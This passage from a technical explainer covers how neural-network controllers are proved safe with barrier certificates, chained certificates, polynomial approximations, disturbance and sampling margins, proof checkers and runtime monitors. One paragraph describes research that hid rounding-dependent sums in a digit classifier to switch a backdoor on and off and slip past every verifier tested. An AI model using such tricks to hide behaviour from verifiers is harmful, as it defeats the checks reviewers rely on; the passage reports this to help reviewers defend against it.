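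To build a chain, the engineer first trains a controller and a certificate for a small square around the goal. The next pair covers a larger square, but only has to bring the spacecraft into the set where the first certificate is at most β. The first controller then takes over, and its certificate guarantees the rest of the trajectory. Each later pair has to bring the spacecraft into the set certified by the pair before it. Every query contains one controller and at most two certificates, however long the chain is.

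Without chaining, an ordinary certificate succeeded in only one of 25 trials. Mandal and colleagues did better by fixing V at a low value in the goal and a high value at unsafe states, so that the network had less to learn. These are some of their results with that improvement, where the starting region is a square that extends the given distance from the goal in each direction:

| Distance | Certificates | Earlier stages | Successful trials | Average time |
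|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | none | 2 of 5 | 1.8 h |
| 4 | 1 | none | 0 of 5 | over 12 h |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 of 5 | 1.8 h |
| 7 | 3 | 3, 5 | 5 of 5 | 2.8 h |
| 11 | 5 | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 5 of 5 | 7.7 h |

The times include training but count only the fastest of five attempts at each earlier stage, so running the attempts one after another would take longer. The longest chain covers a square with 13 times the area of the largest square that a single certificate covered.

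The engineer has to choose the intermediate squares, and Mandal and colleagues leave a general method for choosing them to future work. The choice affects how long the process takes. Reaching a distance of 5 took 2.7 hours on average with the chain through 3 and 4, and 3.8 hours with the chain through 2, 3 and 4. Chaining is also restrictive, because each stage has to end inside a set that the previous certificate covers. A conservative certificate covers a smaller set, so the next stage has a smaller target.

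Mandal and colleagues trained a new controller at every stage, so their proof covers five controllers and a program that switches between them, not one large existing network. The argument also allows the same controller at every stage, so an engineer could try to chain certificates around a single fixed network, but their results don't show how well that would work. Chaining makes sense when small regions are easy to verify, the full region isn't, and retraining is acceptable.

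### Replacing the network with a polynomial

If a polynomial p(x) is always within μ of the network's output, the network behaves like p(x) + e for some error e between −μ and μ. The engineer can treat e as a disturbance and look for a barrier that works for all its possible values. For a plant x' = f(x, u), the third condition becomes

∇B(x) · f(x, p(x) + e) < 0 for every x with B(x) = 0 and every e from −μ to μ.

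This condition has one more variable than the original but no network. If the plant is also polynomial, a barrier search can use sum-of-squares optimization, which proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *An Iterative Scheme of Safe Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Systems*, build p from the network's values on a grid. In one dimension, with x scaled to run from 0 to 1, the formula for degree d is

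p(x) = Σ h(c/d) · C(d, c) · x^c · (1 − x)^(d−c),

where h is the network, c runs from 0 to d and C(d, c) is a binomial coefficient. These are called Bernstein polynomials. If h never changes more than L times as fast as x, the error is at most L/(2√d).

For each network, their program computes the largest starting region that it can prove safe. If this region is too small, the program adjusts the barrier and uses the new barrier to guide another round of training. It found a safe controller for each of the 12 benchmark systems within three rounds. The controllers had four layers of 20 sigmoid neurons or five layers of 30. The total time, including training, ranged from 36 seconds for a system with two state variables to 6,209 seconds for one with nine. An additional system with 12 state variables took about 15 hours.

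A competing tool, nncontroller, trains the controller and barrier jointly, as described earlier. It was faster on systems with two or three state variables but found nothing within 10,000 seconds for any system with six or more.

The proof needs more margin when a polynomial replaces the network. In the small example, the state moves inwards at 0.49 at x = 1.5. The polynomial may be off by μ in one direction, and the disturbance then adds another μ, so the proof is certain to succeed only if μ is below about 0.245. On the region from −3 to 3, the error formula guarantees this only when the polynomial's degree reaches about 2,400. A sharper estimate based on the network's curvature lowers the degree to about 115, still high for one neuron. For a boundary at ±1.998, μ would have to be below about 0.0003.

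In their worked example, Yang and colleagues replace a controller with a cubic polynomial and give its error as at most 0.05. The controller's output varies so much over the region that the general formula can't give a bound below about 1.1 for degree three, so the 0.05 must also come from a sharper estimate. The safety proof depends on that estimate being correct.

Sum-of-squares solvers also use rounded arithmetic, so their barriers still need an exact check. *Synthesizing Barrier Certificates of Neural Network Controlled Continuous Systems via Approximations* (Sha, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses the polynomial to generate candidates and SMT solvers to identify which of them are real barriers.

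An engineer can also choose the error bound before the network exists. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) starts with a conventional controller that repeatedly plans ahead by solving an optimization problem and is designed to tolerate any input error up to a fixed size. A network that provably imitates this controller to within that error inherits its safety guarantee. The engineer has to supply the robust controller, which gives up some performance to tolerate the error.

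Replacing the network with a polynomial is most useful when the network is deep but fairly smooth, the plant is polynomial, and the margin is large. If the network is steep or the margin is small, a verifier that keeps the network in the query is a better choice.

### Where the invariant comes from

Somebody still has to find an invariant, but for cruise control it is the formula for braking distance, which doesn't depend on the network. Teuber and colleagues analyzed the plant once and used the same rule for all three networks. If they had searched directly for a barrier around a fixed controller, each round of retraining would require a new search, or at least another check of the old barrier with the plant in the query.

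The invariant can also be computed instead of supplied by a person. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) uses reachability calculations over a short period to find a set of states where some admissible input can always keep the system inside the set, whatever the disturbances. It then proves the result in differential dynamic logic. Any controller whose control inputs stay within the resulting envelope is safe, so the calculation does not involve a network.

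The reply is stronger when the plant has many state variables. Leaving out the network doesn't make a high-dimensional invariant easy to find, and the cruise-control, highway and collision-avoidance rules involve at most four physical quantities. The reply also applies in part to the other two methods. Each query in a certificate chain still contains a controller, and a polynomial replacement needs a proved error bound, which depends on the network.

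Some of the difficulty also moves into training. A network has to obey the rule at every state in the invariant, and most of the networks in these studies didn't on the first attempt. Teuber and colleagues say a shortage of safe networks is holding back further case studies.

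## What a finished proof guarantees about the deployed controller

Suppose a supplier submits a barrier function, the dReal queries and an "unsat" answer to each of them, and a reviewer has to accept or reject this as evidence that a controller is safe. If the solver is correct, the answers prove two things:

- Every trajectory of x' = f(x) that starts with B(x) ≤ 0 keeps B(x) ≤ 0 for all time.
- The set where B(x) ≤ 0 contains every starting state in the query and no unsafe one.

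Both statements are about the formula f and the sets in the query files. They apply to the real machine only as far as f describes the plant, the network and how they interact, so the reviewer should start with the query files.

### Disturbances and errors in the plant model

No plant follows its equation exactly, because wind pushes it, parts wear out, and the model omits some effects. The usual remedy is to add a disturbance term w, bounded between −m and m, to the closed-loop equation and have the solver search over every allowed w as well as every state.

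In the small example, the closed loop becomes

x' = x − 2 tanh(2x) + w.

For B = x² − 0.25, the boundary is at x = ±0.5. The Lie derivative is 2x(x − 2 tanh(2x) + w), which equals −1.023 + w at x = 0.5 and −1.023 − w at x = −0.5. Both are negative as long as |w| is below about 1.02. If |w| is bounded by m = 1.02, dReal has to return "unsat" at its default tolerance of 0.001. With m = 1.03, there is a real violation. The proof allows the disturbance to change at any moment, because it only requires the motion at the boundary to point inwards.

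Moving the boundary to ±0.66 raises the limit to about 1.07. A constant push above that limit carries the state from zero past every boundary, so no barrier can contain it.

The extra variable w makes the search larger, but the engineer can often eliminate it. Here w enters the Lie derivative linearly, so its worst value is at one end of its range. The condition becomes 2x(x − 2 tanh(2x)) + 2|x|m < 0. The value of m has to come from measurements or physics, and the reviewer should ask for that evidence separately.

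Tuncali and colleagues' query has no disturbance term and assumes a straight path, although they trained the network on a path with corners. On a curve, the path's changing direction adds a term to θ', as a steering error would. For the earlier example, with V = 1, h = 0.1d + 0.4θ and W = d² + 2dθ + 6θ², W falls at a rate of more than 2 everywhere on the boundary W = 12. An error of e in θ' changes that rate by at most about 17e, so the barrier still works if the path's direction at the nearest point turns by up to 0.1 radians per time unit. At a corner the angle error jumps, so the engineer has to check separately that the car's state is still inside the ellipse after the jump.

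### Controllers that act at intervals

The barrier condition assumes that the controller adjusts its input continuously. A digital controller reads the state every T time units and holds its input in between. In the small example, without a disturbance, the state at the next reading is

e^T x − 2(e^T − 1) tanh(2x).

With T = 0.7, a state at 0.5 reaches −0.54 by the next reading, outside the interval the continuous proof certifies. With T = 1.3, it reaches −2.23, and no input of size 2 can bring it back.

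The best remedy is to prove the condition for the sampled system, as in the previous section's example with T = 0.1. This requires a formula or a guaranteed bound for the state at the next reading. A cruder method treats the delay as a disturbance. While x is between −0.5 and 0.5, the state changes at a rate of at most 2.03, and the network's output changes at most four times as fast as the state. The held input therefore differs from the continuous one by at most 8.1T, which is less than 1.02 if T is at most 0.125. The true limit is about 0.67, so this method is safe but requires readings five times as often as necessary.

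*Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) works with sampled states from the start. It enlarges the invariant set to cover motion between readings and requires the enlarged set to contain no unsafe state. It also lets engineers skip the enlargement, on empirical grounds, if the sampling period is short enough. A reviewer who finds this shortcut in a submission should ask how far the state can move between readings, because the argument is not a proof without that bound.

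T must be the longest interval that can occur, including delays when the processor is busy. *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, by Xu, Ganguli and colleagues, identifies timing uncertainty and imperfect perception as practical limitations of autonomous-system components.

### Sensor noise and perception

If a sensor reading is off by e, the network computes its output from x + e instead of x. The query can also include e as a bounded variable, but e appears inside the network's formula, so it makes the query harder to solve than w does.

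A large margin for one kind of error doesn't imply a large margin for another. These are the limits for three boundaries in the small example, rounded down, with each column assuming that the other two errors are zero:

| Boundary | Disturbance | Sensor error | Time between readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.5 | 1.02 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| ±1.5 | 0.49 | 1.01 | 1.08 |
| ±1.998 | 0.00064 | 0.097 | 1.23 |

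Moving the boundary from ±0.5 to ±1.5 halves the tolerance for disturbances but nearly triples the tolerance for sensor errors. At ±1.5 the controller is so close to its maximum output that the exact sensor reading hardly matters. Since real errors occur together, the final query should include all of them.

Perception is harder because its error may have no limit to put in the query. A camera system that estimates the distance to a painted line could be off by any amount in bad light. Test data can show how often the error exceeded 0.1, but can't prove that it will never do so in use. The guarantee then applies only if the error stays within the assumed limit, and the reviewer has to judge that assumption on statistical evidence.

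Some proofs leave no margin for error. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) describes a robot that can only stand still or move towards a wall at distance p. It may choose any speed v with Tv ≤ p, which is safe in exact arithmetic. But at p = 0 the only safe speed is zero, and the slightest error causes a collision. Letting the robot reverse solves this, but braking earlier doesn't, because repeated small errors can still bring the robot to the wall.

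They found a similar weakness in the VerSAILLE cruise-control rule from the previous section. That rule relies on the car being able to brake at exactly its maximum rate, so a car on the edge of the invariant is unsafe if it brakes slightly less hard. They revised the rule and proved the new version safe for acceleration errors of up to 1.0.

### Rounding in the deployed network

dReal treats the weights and activation functions in a query as exact mathematical objects, while a processor rounds after almost every operation. Tuncali and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the deployed network uses the same weights and functions as the dReal query. A reviewer needs evidence for that assumption.

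Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show how badly a verifier's guarantee can fail for a deployed network. In standard double precision, evaluated from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. They hid such sums in a network that recognizes handwritten digits and used the results to switch a backdoor on or off. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly at one precision and 0.11% at another. Every verifier they tested, including versions of the CROWN family, missed some of these backdoors, because verifiers bound the ideal network rather than the one that runs. Exact arithmetic in the verifier wouldn't help, since the deployed network would still round.

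An attacker has to plant such backdoors. In an ordinary controller the rounding errors are small, but they still have to fit within the proof's margin. Tuncali and colleagues' main query guarantees a margin of only 0.000001. In the example above, where a steering error of e changes the rate by up to 17e, that margin covers steering errors of up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. A single rounding at single precision can cause an error of that size in a command between 1 and 2. But the actual margin at that boundary is more than 2, which covers steering errors of 0.1. An easy remedy is therefore to ask the supplier to rerun the query at the chosen boundary with a larger required margin, and to compare the result with a bound on the rounding error.

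Szász and colleagues expect a verifier for deployed networks to need strong assumptions about the hardware and software. Bound propagation is reliable if the network always performs its operations in the same order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding as the network. These conditions are reasonable for a small controller on a dedicated chip but harder to meet on a GPU, where the order of operations can vary from run to run.

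Fixed-point arithmetic, which represents numbers as scaled integers, makes the errors easier to bound. Teuber and colleagues first prove that the system remains safe with errors up to a certain size, then use the tool Daisy to generate code whose errors stay within that limit. For a controller that sets the robot's speed, they proved safety with sensor and output errors of up to 0.25 each. Daisy could then use at most 17 bits per number instead of 32, which cut the running time from 68 processor cycles to 30. For a cruise-control network with 256 neurons, allowing for errors raised the verification time from 2 minutes to 9.3, and generating the code took about 1.5 hours.

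### Retrained networks and untested regions

A proof covers one set of weights, so retraining the network, removing neurons, or rounding the weights to save memory invalidates it. A reviewer can check that the device uses the verified weights by comparing their checksum with that of the weights used to generate the query. After retraining, a good first step is to rerun the query with the old barrier and the new network. If that succeeds, the engineer doesn't need to search for a new barrier.

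If the new network is close to the old one, the disturbance margin may already cover the change. In the small example, any continuous controller whose output at ±0.5 is within 1.02 of the original's keeps the interval invariant.

The solver also searches only the region specified in the query. Tuncali and colleagues require their ellipse to lie inside that region, and a reviewer should look for a query that proves it does. If it doesn't, a trajectory could leave the checked region, as in the cart-and-pole example.

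The certified set may also be smaller than the range in which people will use the machine. If someone switches on the steering controller when the car is 4 units from the line, and B is positive there, the proof doesn't apply, even though the car is within its safety limit of 5. Software can evaluate B first and keep the controller off if B is positive. It can also check that conditions the model holds constant, such as the car's speed, match the values in the model.

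### Whether to trust the checker

A solver can have faults, like the sine bug described earlier, so a reviewer may want one of the proofs that dReal can write for a separate checker. In the Kepler conjecture test by Gao and colleagues, dReal returned "unsat" for 107 of 916 formulas with a five-minute limit for each, and the checker confirmed 72 of those. dReal solved one of the confirmed formulas in 1.7 seconds, but its proof was over two million lines long and took 204 seconds to check. A reviewer can reasonably ask for a checked proof of a small query.

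Verifiers built for neural networks have also returned wrong answers. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples that standard attacks can't find. A verifier that reports any of these cases as "verified" must contain a bug. They found three such verifiers:

- alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT both gave false proofs for some image networks with average-pooling layers. The two programs share a library that made a wrong assumption about these layers. Its developers have since fixed it.
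- The 2023 version of Marabou "verified" all ten false claims about one tanh network and nearly all those about two transformer networks. Its developers suspected the connection to an external optimizer, but nobody established the cause.

None of the tools gave a false proof for the fully connected ReLU networks, which are the closest to typical controllers. The tanh result is more worrying for control, although the 2024 version of Marabou didn't repeat the error.

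In the first case, two programs returned the same wrong answer, which shows a limit of cross-checking. If a reviewer asks for a second verifier, it should not share its core library with the first.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the field's main competition handles wrong answers. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, but the organizers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they can penalize a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that violated the specification slightly, so "proved" and "refuted" could both count as correct for the same problem. Since 2026, a counterexample counts against another tool's proof only if it satisfies the specification exactly when run in a fixed software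 environment.

Independently checked certificates are stronger evidence than agreement between tools. Marabou splits a query into cases until the linear constraints in each case contradict each other. By Farkas' lemma, some weighted sum of those constraints always makes the contradiction obvious. For example, x + y ≤ 1, x ≥ 0.8 and y ≥ 0.5 can't all hold, because adding the last two gives x + y ≥ 1.3. The certificate lists the cases and the weights, so the checker only has to compute the sums and confirm that the cases cover every possibility.

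*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, by Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, presents a checker that uses exact arithmetic, with a formal proof that if it accepts a certificate, the query has no solution. The checker accepted all 456 certificates tested, which came from a collision-prediction network with 137 ReLU neurons and a robot controller with 32. Marabou took about 5.5 seconds per query on average, and the checker took about 25.

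The method doesn't yet cover networks with smooth activation functions like tanh, because Marabou produces no certificates for them. Desmartin and colleagues also switched off some of the shortcuts that Marabou needs for larger problems, and they left out certificates over 5 MB. Each certificate covers a query about the network alone. The method therefore suits the divided proofs of the previous section, where a theorem prover handles the plant, but not a dReal query that combines a tanh controller with the plant's equations.

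### Monitoring when no proof is available

If the verifier runs out of time, a fallback is to check the barrier while the system is running. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, propose a monitor that repeats these steps:

1. Read the current state.
2. Compute a region that contains every state the system could reach within a lookahead time h, plus two reading intervals.
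3. Check the barrier conditions in that region only.
4. If they fail anywhere in it, raise a warning so that a backup controller can take over.

The monitor needs limits on the controller's output but no access to the network, so the size of the controller doesn't matter.

The monitor gives a weaker assurance than an offline proof. If it has raised no warning, it guarantees only that the barrier conditions hold along the current trajectory for the next h units of time. This guarantee requires that the predicted region contains the system's actual motion, which depends on the plant model, and that each check finishes before the next reading.

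The test system was one satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a control interval of 0.1 seconds. One barrier network, with eight layers of 16 neurons, was too large for an offline verifier to check in two hours. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, well within the control interval. But the guarantee holds only if every check finishes on time, which an average doesn't show.

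The number of warnings depended heavily on the lookahead. With the same barrier, the monitor flagged 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead and 164 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. A flagged run isn't necessarily dangerous, because the predicted region also contains states the satellite would never have reached. But a short lookahead leaves the backup controller little time. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that the backup may react too late if the system is already close to leaving the certified set. The lookahead therefore has to be at least as long as the backup needs to bring the system to safety, and the reviewer should ask for a proof that the backup can do so.
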